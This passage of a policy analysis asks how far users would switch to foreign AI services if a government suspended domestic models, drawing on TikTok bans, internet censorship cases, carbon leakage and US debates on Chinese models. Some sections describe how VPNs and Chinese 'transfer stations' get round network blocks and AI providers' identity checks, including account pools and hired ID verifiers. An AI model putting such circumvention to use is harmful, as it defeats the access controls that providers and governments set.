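| Friends and audience | Users had time to rebuild some of them elsewhere | Most were back on TikTok within a day | Matter much less |
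| Expected length | Unclear, then permanent | Unclear, then 14 hours | Depends on the order and any extensions |
| App stores | Removed TikTok, which also blocked Indian users | Removed TikTok for under four weeks | Can't stop people using a website |

The available substitutes matter at least as much for AI as they did for TikTok. After both bans, people mostly chose a familiar app that did a similar job. For many people who lose a suspended assistant, that would be an older model from the same company, if the order leaves one available. But Meta could launch Reels within a week because India hadn't banned Meta. An industry-wide order would cover most of the domestic companies able to respond that quickly, giving foreign providers and makers of fallback models the opportunity to attract those users.

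Friends and audiences matter much less for AI assistants than for social apps. An answer from Claude is no worse because the user's friends have moved to DeepSeek. Some ties remain, such as saved conversations, an assistant's memory of its user, or instructions that colleagues share, but users can leave without waiting for anyone else. They could return just as easily, because they wouldn't be leaving new friends or followers behind. Leakage among individual users could therefore rise faster than it did with social apps. It could also reverse faster, unless people found the foreign assistant better or cheaper.

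Because users of AI assistants have weak social ties to one another, leakage to foreign providers is also easier to measure in advance. Researchers could pay a random sample of people to give up all the major American assistants for a month and record what they used instead. Such an experiment would miss the effect of everyone leaving together, which matters for TikTok but should be small for AI assistants. It would also miss the new products, advertising and shortages caused by a real suspension order.

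After TikTok shut down in the United States, advertising prices on Meta's platforms rose by 10% as advertisers competed for limited space, according to Columbia Business School. A foreign AI provider short of capacity might likewise raise its prices or slow its service, which would limit how many users switch to it.

People respond to the expected length of an order before it starts. Participants in the TikTok experiment put the chance of a ban at 46% on average, and the rush to RedNote began five days before the shutdown. If a government announced an AI suspension in advance, some users would open foreign accounts during the notice period. A study that measured from the first day of the order would count those users as the foreign provider's existing customers and underestimate leakage.

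App stores would matter less in an AI suspension than they did with TikTok. Domestic providers can switch off closed models themselves, so a government would need the stores only to keep foreign assistants out. Removing DeepSeek's app would slow down casual users, but they could still open its website in a browser unless the government also ordered network operators to block the site.

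## How well can a state block foreign online services?

A government that suspended its own AI industry could try to keep users from switching to foreign AI services by blocking them. Past blocks of social networks and news sites suggest that this would stop much of the casual use. Most people with a strong reason to use a foreign service would still find a way to reach it, unless the government was willing to damage the rest of the internet too.

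### From legal orders to shutdowns

The mildest method is to legally order the foreign provider to geoblock the country's users itself. This can work well if the provider hopes to return, as TikTok did in India. A Chinese AI company might be less cooperative during an American suspension, when millions of potential customers would be looking for a replacement.

If the provider refuses, the government can order domestic network operators to interfere with the connection. To open a website, a phone first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, the domain name system. An operator can set its directory to return a false answer, but users can get around this within a minute by switching to a directory run abroad. Blocking the numerical address itself is stronger, but the site can move to a new address. The block may also cut off unrelated sites, because large cloud companies often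 host many sites at the same address.

Operators can also install equipment that inspects traffic. Encryption hides what a user does on a site, but the site's name is usually visible when the connection opens, and VPN traffic often has recognisable patterns. The equipment can cut the connection or slow it until the service is too frustrating to use. VPN developers respond by disguising their traffic as ordinary web browsing. According to Human Rights in China (2026), leaked documents show that China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, has become much better at identifying which VPN a person is using.

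A government can make VPNs harder to get by having Apple and Google remove them from their app stores, but people who already have the apps can keep using them, as with TikTok in the United States.

The two strongest methods, allowing only approved sites and shutting down the internet entirely, affect far more than the targeted services. Under the first, operators block everything the government hasn't approved, including most VPN servers. Users then have to reach blocked services through an approved one, for example by hiding a relay on a permitted cloud platform. A full shutdown disconnects everyone except people with satellite equipment or a foreign mobile signal near the border.

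### Free access that few students used

Most Chinese internet users don't bypass the Great Firewall, even though doing so is fairly cheap. About 3% regularly buy tools to get past it, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). To test whether cost was the reason, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They gave a random group of the students who didn't already have such a tool free access to a fast one for 18 months. Setting it up took less than a minute.

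Only 55% of the students who received free access to the tool for bypassing the firewall, without further encouragement, activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the firewall tool then hardly used it, so only about 40% of the group became active users. Almost none of these users read blocked foreign news, but they spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, most of all on Google's services.

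Other students were also encouraged to read foreign news. Newsletters describing foreign outlets had little effect. Four quizzes had a much larger effect; they paid $2.50 for correct answers, which students could find on the Chinese site of The New York Times. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% later paid to renew their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news until they tried it.

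The low take-up would be a poor forecast for AI, because people who have just lost an assistant already know how useful it was. The quiz result may be more relevant. If people try a foreign assistant in the first week of a suspension and like it, they will resist a block in the second week more than one that was in place from the start.

On 29 September 2014, China blocked Instagram, a service people there already used. In a sample of posts tagged with a location in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure. In a single day, the VPN Express app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which makes sense because the heaviest users had the most to lose. People who tag their location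 may not be typical users.

Chen and Yang note that many of these people then used their new VPNs to visit sites that China had blocked for years. A block on foreign AI could have a similar side effect. An American who installed a VPN to reach DeepSeek could also use it to get around any later block, including one on a more dangerous service.

### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

In May 2017 Ukraine blocked VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, as part of its sanctions on 468 Russian companies. Ukrainians could still legally reach it through a VPN. The ban didn't apply in Crimea, which Russia had annexed, so Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* compares users there with those living up to 50 km north of the Crimean border. The two groups' activity had followed a similar trend before the ban.

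Golovchenko writes on The Journal of Politics blog (2021) that at least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging in a month or more after the ban, but they posted much less. Activity fell as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones, which suggests that political loyalty didn't decide who got around the block. Golovchenko argues that people connected less often because using a VPN took a few extra seconds.

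The research group Watcher estimated that VKontakte lost 3.7 million Ukrainian users in the two weeks after the announcement, while Facebook gained 2.2 million, according to DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?*. This seems to contradict the 90%, but the difference may come from how users were counted. Someone who logs in once a month counts as remaining in Golovchenko's measure but could easily be missed in a two-week count, and someone who connects through a VPN in Poland may look like a Polish user. Facebook's gain equals 59% of VKontakte's loss, but the share of users who switched may be different because many Ukrainians probably already had accounts on both networks.

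Analysts for NATO's strategic communications centre studied more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles and found about a third as many active users as before the ban. Those who stayed had become more closely connected and more hostile to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* (2019) attributes part of this to the departure of most pro-Ukrainian groups, which left the others without opposition. This is compatible with Golovchenko's result, because he measured how much people posted, while the NATO analysts looked at who was left.

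Golovchenko expects a ban to reduce use if it makes the service significantly harder to reach, if people can switch to a similar legal service, as Ukrainians could with Facebook, and if the banned service is already well known. A block on foreign AI would therefore work much better if the suspension order left good fallback models on sale. It could also increase the use of obscure foreign services, since people could discover them from a published list of blocked sites.

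### Russia, Iran and Turkey

Russia's first blocks were easy to evade. Its internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent network operators a list of banned sites, but the journalist Irina Borogan told Hromadske that anyone could reach them through a VPN or even simpler tools. In April 2018 the regulator tried to block Telegram, a messaging service that had refused to give the security services its encryption keys. Telegram kept moving to new addresses at Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of those addresses, which disrupted unrelated shops, games and business services, but Telegram kept working for most people. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

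A 2019 law let Russia's regulator install inspection equipment inside operators' networks and control it centrally, instead of relying on each operator to apply a blocklist. Russia used this equipment against Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and YouTube became very slow there in 2024. Apple removed several VPN apps from its Russian store the same year. In 2025 the authorities began cutting mobile internet in some regions except for a list of approved services, and in February 2026 they started slowing Telegram. The regulator had become much better at making a service unpleasant to use since its failure in 2018, but this took years of preparation. A government that ordered a three-month AI suspension could do the same only if it had already built such a system.

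Evasion can spread widely when the blocked services are useful to almost everyone, as in Iran. The country has blocked Facebook, YouTube and Twitter since 2009 and Instagram since 2022. VPN use is so common there that a 2024 ban on unlicensed VPNs did little to change it. In emergencies, the government has cut most connections to the outside world, for about a week in November 2019 and again during the war with Israel in June 2025 and the protests of January 2026. A shutdown stops nearly all use of foreign AI, but it also stops exports, research and calls to relatives abroad.

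Turkey blocked Twitter on 20 March 2014 by having internet providers change their DNS records. Users switched to Google's DNS servers and painted the servers' addresses on walls, so the government blocked Twitter's IP addresses too. The Constitutional Court ruled against the ban within two weeks. Turkey's block of Wikipedia lasted much longer, from April 2017 to January 2020. Because Wikipedia encrypts its pages, providers couldn't block only the articles the government disliked and had to block the whole site. The Constitutional Court again found a violation of free expression, this time after more than two and a half years.

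Nabi, in *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile*, uses web rankings, search trends and YouTube statistics to argue that blocking is ineffective and makes the blocked material more popular. Such data may be a better measure of curiosity than of sustained use. Use fell substantially in the Instagram and VKontakte cases, where researchers could follow people's activity on the blocked service itself.

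### How Chinese users reach Claude

The closest precedent for blocking AI is in China, where both the government and the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT restrict access to them. Chinese law requires public AI services to register. In 2024, the country's internet regulator penalised sites that offered ChatGPT, the South China Morning Post reported, and in July OpenAI began blocking connections from China to its programming interface.

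Anthropic has gone further, adding the successive checks that *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes. Customers have to provide a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places it doesn't serve. In April 2026 it began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) reports that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code that month, though he didn't know whether the new check was the cause.

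Many Chinese users get around these barriers through "transfer stations", which are resellers' servers outside China that each hold a pool of Claude accounts. The customer changes one web address in their software and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server forwards the request from one of its accounts and returns the answer, so Anthropic sees only the reseller's server. If Anthropic bans an account, the reseller uses another. Specialised suppliers provide new accounts and phone numbers. According to Qian, they also provide people in poorer countries who pass the identity check in person.

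Resellers often charge about a tenth of the official price. They can share one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, collect free credits with newly registered accounts, or buy accounts opened with stolen cards. Some substitute a cheaper model without telling customers. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Chinese developers say that resellers sell customers' conversations as training data, but Qian couldn't verify how common this is. Much of the article relies on informal conversations and public discussions, so it is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

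Chinese authorities acted against the trade in 2026. In May, a Shanghai reseller known online as 瓜皮 said that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models and that he expected to be convicted. Some competitors closed at once, according to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), and wholesalers started asking resellers for an internet business licence. On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about leaked data and weak security at transfer stations, in a notice translated by Sinocism. A wider clean-up followed that summer. In August, 田畅 wrote in *清查AI中转站* (2026) that these channels were shrinking quickly and that small firms would have to choose between Chinese models, legal access through a foreign entity and higher compliance costs.

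The trade survived the arrests. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026), published in late September, reports that the security company Team Cymru found 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and eventually more than 80,000. Team Cymru kept searching, so the increase doesn't show that the market was growing. There is also no comparable count from before the arrests, so the police may have closed many resellers. But no hosting company had more than about 11% of the servers, which makes it hard to shut down many of them at once.

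Team Cymru also studied traffic to 304 of the servers over eight days in late August. About 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these servers 14 terabytes, or roughly 440 megabytes per address per day. That is more than anyone could type, so most of it probably came from coding tools that send whole files with each request, or from offices and smaller resellers that share an address. The people who take the trouble to use a transfer station therefore seem to include some very heavy users.

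Resale may also happen inside Chinese AI products. In a report on 10 September, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of secretly passing customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. It alleged that Moonshot sent more than 23 million requests between May and July and that DeepSeek sent 12.1 million in 14 days of July, according to 24 Канал's *Китай начал расследование в отношении DeepSeek и Moonshot AI*. Anthropic competes with both companies. China's foreign ministry said it didn't know the details, but the internet regulator has questioned executives at both companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *涉將敏感數據傳至Claude 美媒：陸調查DeepSeek、月之暗面*.

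If the accusation is true, some of the apparent leakage to foreign providers could return to the suspended provider. If an American order stopped Claude only for users in the United States, a user in Ohio might switch to Kimi, and Moonshot might send the user's question to Claude through an account in Singapore. A worldwide order would end this rerouting, and could also make the foreign service worse just as new customers arrived.

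Anthropic wants to keep Chinese users out, while the Chinese government had little interest in stopping them when Qian wrote about the trade in May. An American block on Chinese AI would reverse these roles, with the government trying to stop its own users and the foreign providers having little interest in keeping them out.

During an American suspension, the government would try to keep users away from foreign providers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, but those companies would have strong reasons to accept them. Americans would therefore need only a connection that appears to come from another country, not stolen accounts or fake identity documents.

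### Which users matter?

A block can look successful or unsuccessful depending on whether officials count people or requests. Suppose that during a suspension, 90 casual users would each make 10 requests a day to a foreign AI service, and 10 determined users would each make 200. A block that stops 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the determined ones would stop 73% of the people and about 32% of the requests.

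| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users without a block | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Users with a block | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Daily requests without a block | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| Daily requests with a block | 180 | 1,800 | 1,980 |

In a hypothetical example, a block reduces the number of users by 73% but the number of requests by only 32%. The transfer stations suggest that heavy users are the most willing to work around a block.

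Stopping casual use may achieve most of what officials want if they fear that ordinary people will come across dangerous advice by accident, but it achieves very little against skilled hackers. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same methods as a Chinese programmer to reach a model without being traced.

The extra seconds that discouraged Ukrainians wouldn't matter to a company that sets up a connection once and then sends thousands of automatic requests through it. But a bank has auditors and contracts, and it could lose its licence, so a clear legal ban with penalties would probably deter it even without a technical block. Small firms with less to lose might ignore the ban.

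### What blocking costs

The Telegram case shows the commercial cost of blocking addresses that many services share. Measures against VPNs would also affect companies that use them to protect staff working from home. Chen and Yang suggest that even China leaves many tools working because businesses depend on them for international connections.

A suspension meant to prevent cyberattacks could also put some users who turn to resellers at risk of such attacks. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California, and her research group tested more than 400 of these resellers, known as transfer stations, and found that nine inserted malicious code into their answers, according to China Newsweek.

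In a democracy, a block also restricts what people can read and whom they can communicate with. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political material from abroad. The Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025, but that law applied to app stores and hosting companies and didn't order network operators to filter traffic. Blocking every foreign AI service would restrict far more speech than that law, which concerned one app's owner, and the government would have to explain why a narrower measure wouldn't work.

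Ukraine imposed its ban by presidential decree. An official at the human rights ombudsman's office objected that nobody may block a website there without a court order, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Why block VKontakte when it provides evidence of Russian war crimes*. The Turkish cases show that courts also need to rule quickly, since a ruling after two years is little help to someone affected by a three-month order. Inspection equipment can also remain in place after the emergency, so a government that installed it to block DeepSeek for three months could later use it against a newspaper.

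Even a strict block wouldn't stop people from using a model they had already downloaded. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* names Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 among the Chinese models that American users can run on their own hardware, which leaves network operators with no connection to cut. Most individuals can't run the largest models at home because the machines are too expensive, but a company in Canada could legally host the same models and sell access to Americans. To stop that, the United States would have to block every such host, including those in friendly countries.

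## How much leakage has climate policy caused, and would a border measure work for AI?

Climate policy has so far caused much less leakage than economic models predict, partly because governments protected the industries most likely to move. An AI suspension would give companies no such protection. A rule against using foreign systems in the suspended class could stop many domestic firms from switching to them, but it wouldn't affect customers abroad.

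### How carbon leaks

The carbon leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, divided by the cut in emissions at home. If a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 100 million tonnes and raises emissions elsewhere by 12 million, the leakage rate is 12%.

A steelmaker that has to pay for its emissions may raise its prices and lose sales to foreign mills that pay nothing. It may also build its next plant abroad. Leakage also occurs through the fuel market, because when one group of countries burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

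Carbon leakage can also be negative, meaning that emissions abroad fall. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, note that a carbon price encourages cleaner technology, which can then spread to countries without one. Carbon leakage can also exceed 100% if the foreign plants that take over production pollute more than the ones they replace. The AI leakage rate can't exceed 100%, because it counts only the share of displaced use that moves to foreign providers.

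### What the models predict

Most predictions come from models of the world economy. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several of them in a project of the Energy Modeling Forum, an international group of energy researchers. Each model used the same data and policy, in which developed countries acted alone to cut world emissions by 10%. The modellers then added a border carbon adjustment, which charges imports for the emissions from making them and refunds the carbon costs of exports.

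Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies.

| | Leakage without a border adjustment | Leakage with one |
|---|---|---|
| Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford | 5% to 19%, mean 12% | 2% to 12%, mean 8% |
| Branger and Quirion | 5% to 25%, mean 14% | −5% to 15%, mean 6% |

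The similar averages offer limited reassurance because 14 of the 25 studies came from one journal issue about the same Energy Modeling Forum project. Chen and colleagues found a higher mean of 27% in a newer set of 25 studies, whose estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. Their set includes more models of single industries and energy sources, which tend to predict more leakage.

Leakage falls as more countries take part. In the newer set, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the predicted leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost sales is 28% if the EU acts alone and 3% if China joins. Leakage from an AI suspension would probably follow a similar pattern, since a joint order by the United States and China would leave users with few capable foreign models.

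### What researchers found afterwards

The EU has required power plants and heavy industry to hold permits for their emissions since 2005. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage in the value or carbon content of trade. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues) found that the permit system led regulated manufacturers to cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable loss of business and no sign that they outsourced carbon-intensive production. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined whether multinationals moved emissions out of the EU. According to Chen and colleagues, the later published version found no significant evidence that they did.

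Other evidence does point to leakage. In four studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, carbon markets pushed investment towards places without them. This happened even in China's regional trial schemes, where a permit cost only about $5 per tonne. In Germany, the effect on investment was small, particularly in energy-intensive industries. A researcher quoted by Clean Energy Wire said that high capital costs make relocation expensive for these industries. The European Parliament's *Economic assessment of Carbon Leakage and Carbon Border Adjustment* (2020) also cites research finding that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 5% more goods and that the carbon intensity of their imports rose by 8%.

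Leakage seems most visible in electricity. When a group of north-eastern American states put a price on power plants' emissions, gas-fired plants in neighbouring states generated more. In one model, California's carbon market has a leakage rate of 45%. Generation can shift between states easily because power from the next state works as well as local power and the lines to carry it already exist.

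### Why the predictions and the findings differ

Free permits are probably the largest reason climate policy has caused little leakage. In 2009 the EU judged that 60% of industrial sectors, which produced 95% of industrial emissions, risked losing business abroad, according to CE Delft (2021). Firms in these sectors received free permits up to a benchmark based on efficient plants. The EU also issued so many permits in the early years that their price collapsed, so a steelmaker, for example, had little reason to move abroad.

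Energy is also a small part of most manufacturers' costs, and some firms could pass the carbon price on to their customers. Moving a cement works means abandoning an expensive plant and shipping a heavy, cheap product back to the same buyers.

Researchers who study individual firms or trade flows also can't detect leakage through the fuel channel, because a change in the world oil price affects regulated and unregulated firms alike. In most models this is the larger channel. The findings therefore show that a mild policy with generous exemptions caused little leakage through trade, but not what a strict policy would have done.

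An AI suspension would be strict because it would take the product off the market. Users could switch without building a factory, and a server in Singapore answers almost as fast as one in Virginia. The nearest equivalent to moving a plant is testing and approving a new model, which takes weeks or months rather than decades. Electricity is therefore a better comparison than cement, and the near-zero leakage estimates for European manufacturing are a poor forecast for AI.

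### One tonne of steel under the EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free permits with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to S&P Global. The calculation has four steps:

1. The importer reports the emissions from making the goods, using either verified figures from the plant or official default values.
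2. It subtracts the emissions for which an EU producer would still get free permits. This is a benchmark for the product multiplied by the CBAM factor, which is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero in 2034.
3. It multiplies the remaining emissions by the certificate price, which follows the price of EU permits.
4. It deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of production.

EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives a price of €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide for the first quarter of 2026. The emissions, benchmark and foreign carbon tax in the table are invented.

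| One tonne of imported steel | |
|---|---|
| Emissions from production | 2.000 tonnes |
| Free amount (1.4 × 97.5%) | 1.365 tonnes |
| Emissions to pay for | 0.635 tonnes |
| Cost at €75.36 per tonne | €47.85 |
| Carbon tax paid abroad | −€5.00 |
| Charge | €42.85 |

An EU mill with the same emissions and benchmark would also pay for 0.635 tonnes, so neither has an advantage. At the same carbon price, the charge on this steel would rise to about €146 in 2034, when the free amount disappears.

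The charge applies to imports from 1 January 2026, but importers buy the certificates for that year in 2027. The certificate price for the second quarter was almost unchanged at €75.28, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*. The charge has hardly begun to cost anyone money, so nobody can yet say how much leakage it prevents.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed closing gaps by adding 180 categories of goods, which would bring in about 7,500 more importers, according to EY (2025). It also proposed rules against misreporting emissions and against redesigning supply chains just to get a lower default value.

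### Exporters' objections

*Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford) reports that India, Brazil and South Africa strongly oppose border charges. Under the UN climate treaty, richer countries are supposed to carry more of the burden, and a border charge moves some of it to poorer exporters. The model comparison supports this complaint. The countries that cut emissions bear three times as much of the economic loss as the others when there is no border adjustment, but the two groups bear equal losses when there is one.

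The charge also gives exporters a reason to retaliate. Its defenders can reply that it treats foreign and domestic steel alike, and that without it the EU's own producers would pay for a benefit everyone shares. Both sides have a point, but the argument about poverty is weak for AI, because the foreign providers most likely to gain from an American suspension are well-funded Chinese companies.

### A border measure for AI

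The equivalent for AI would be a rule that nobody may sell or use a system in the suspended class within the country, wherever it comes from. A charge would not give equal treatment, because foreign providers could pay to sell systems that domestic providers are banned from selling. A charge would also have to be based on something measurable. Steel has a weight and a known amount of carbon, but a bill for a million tokens looks the same whether the system translated text or wrote malicious code.

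For a ban, the government only has to decide whether each model belongs in the class. It can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. For a foreign closed model, it could follow the EU's use of default values and presume that any model above some amount of training computation is in the class until its provider submits it for testing. This would be fair only if the same presumption applied to domestic models.

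Technical blocking is one way to enforce the ban, but a government can also put legal duties on companies within its reach.

| Point of enforcement | Duty | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Stop running suspended models for customers | Hosts abroad and a firm's own servers |
| App stores | Remove foreign assistants that use them | Websites and installed copies |
| Payment companies | Refuse payments to providers that defy the ban | Free services and resellers |
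| Public procurement | Exclude suppliers that use suspended models | Firms with no government customers |
| Firms that use AI | Stop using the models and declare compliance | Small firms that ignore the law |

Cloud hosts and large firms are probably the most useful places to enforce a border measure, because they have the most to lose. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). An order to those providers would end that use within a day, although Airbnb might then try to host a model itself.

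Pressing large hosts too hard could backfire. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the biggest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. During a suspension, some firms would presumably accept worse security to keep a tool they depend on.

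### Where the measure fails

Model weights don't pass through customs, and officials would depend on audits and whistleblowers to find the copies that firms had downloaded.

Foreign models can also be hard to recognise once someone has modified them. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on Qwen, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor, is built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The EU has a similar problem with imported goods that contain steel, and has responded by proposing to extend its border measure to more products. For AI, it would be simpler to test what a model can do, regardless of its origin.

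The ban also leaves out foreign models that fall below the threshold, as Kimi K3 did under the earlier sample definition. The National Law Review cites American government evaluations which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models in May 2026, and that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released about six months earlier. If an order suspended only the newest American systems, many Chinese models would stay legal and the border measure would ban few models.

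The largest gap in a border measure is customers abroad. Suppose that half of the 80 displaced users in the earlier example live abroad, and that the measure cuts the foreign firm's attraction at home to a quarter of its previous level.

| | Users at home who go foreign | Users abroad who go foreign | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No border measure | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Partly effective measure | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 35% |
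| Perfect measure | 0 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 25% |

A full carbon border adjustment refunds exporters' carbon costs so that they can compete in foreign markets. The AI equivalent would let American providers keep selling suspended models abroad. That would protect their sales, but the dangerous systems would keep running and Americans could reach them through a VPN. This exemption would make sense only if officials were worried solely about domestic misuse, which is hard to imagine for a model that can attack computer networks anywhere.

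Trade law is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but for services, a country must treat them like domestic ones only in sectors it has agreed to open. A ban that applied to domestic and foreign models alike would be easier to defend than one aimed at China. The United States could also invoke the national security exception. But a threshold that happened to exempt every American model and cover every Chinese one would look like protectionism, and China could retaliate long before any trade court ruled.

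A ban on use would also raise legal and practical questions. Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* says that restricting open-source models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also points to American companies' overseas operations, such as Apple's use of Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Applying the ban to foreign subsidiaries would put Apple at a disadvantage there, but exempting them would give other companies a reason to move their AI work to foreign offices.

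### Would idle chips end up serving foreign models?

Suspending AI models would leave much computing power unused. Its price could then fall, as the price of coal can when less is burned, and this could help others do what the policy was meant to stop. Climate modelling gives reason to take this risk seriously, because border charges do little to reduce leakage through fuel markets, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

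Böhringer, Fischer and Rutherford explain that a fuel's price falls most when producers keep supplying almost as much as before. Data centres fit that description well in the short run, because their chips are already installed and an owner gains from renting them out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. Anthropic would badly need the income because it has made large commitments to buy computing power.

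Foreign providers would want the idle American chips just as their new customers arrived. In the earlier example, the foreign firm has to grow from 10 users to 50 at once, and renting those chips could make that possible. American cloud companies could also use them to run foreign open-weight models for their own customers, unless the border measure prevented it.

Much of the capacity would probably stay with the suspended companies, which could use it to run fallback models or train their next systems. If the order did not cover training, more capable models might therefore arrive sooner. Owners could also keep chips idle to hold up rental prices. In some climate models, leakage through the oil market falls sharply, or even becomes negative, when OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, restricts supply in this way. Three companies dominate American cloud computing, but they would risk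 an antitrust case if they agreed to withhold capacity.

Limits on renting chips could therefore restrict how many customers foreign providers can serve in any country, which a domestic ban can't do. The United States already has a partial limit. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because the department thinks chips sold there are more likely to reach China.

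The rule has gaps that matter for a suspension. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), and several of China's largest AI developers belong to such companies. It is also aimed mainly at data centres abroad, so it may not cover a Chinese firm that rents idle chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, could let the Commerce Department close that second gap. Neither the rule nor the Act would stop a French provider from renting the same chips.

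### What Washington has considered since July

The US government has not suspended its own AI industry, but it has spent months discussing limits on companies' use of Chinese models. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the discussion returned to earlier ideas, including adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List (a trade blacklist) and issuing an official security warning. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* also describes a possible executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures.

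The White House then leaned towards banning particular Chinese models rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same article reports that OpenAI signed an industry letter against regulating open-weight models while privately lobbying for limits on the Chinese ones. Officials also considered forbidding American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, the administration dropped these plans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

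The companies' positions followed their interests fairly closely. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with the cheap Chinese ones, while cloud companies earn money from hosting whatever models their customers want. In an actual suspension, OpenAI and Anthropic would push much harder for a border measure, and the cloud companies would have even more reason to resist one, because foreign models might be the best they could still sell.

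The only ban so far is the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies, which dates from late July but which the government published only on 19 October, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The order also covers outside suppliers' products developed using DeepSeek. China's commerce ministry called the restrictions discriminatory and threatened "all necessary measures", as The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports. Beijing would have a weaker case against a rule that also suspended American models, though it would probably still object.

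China may limit leakage for its own reasons. In October it proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If those restrictions covered its best new open-weight models, American users would have fewer good substitutes during a suspension, with or without a US border measure.

In November, officials were discussing a milder step that would require American companies to say on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne reports that the aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, and that it was unclear how much support the idea had. Two House committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker about their use of Chinese models. The government itself had used an Alibaba model on a federal website to help people search proposed regulations.

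Disclosure would not stop a company from switching during a suspension, and some firms might treat a competitor's notice as a recommendation. It could still help officials prepare for a border measure. They would know on the first day which large firms already ran foreign models and who hosted them, and researchers would have a baseline for measuring how many more switched.

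## Did the 2010 US deepwater drilling moratorium send rigs abroad?

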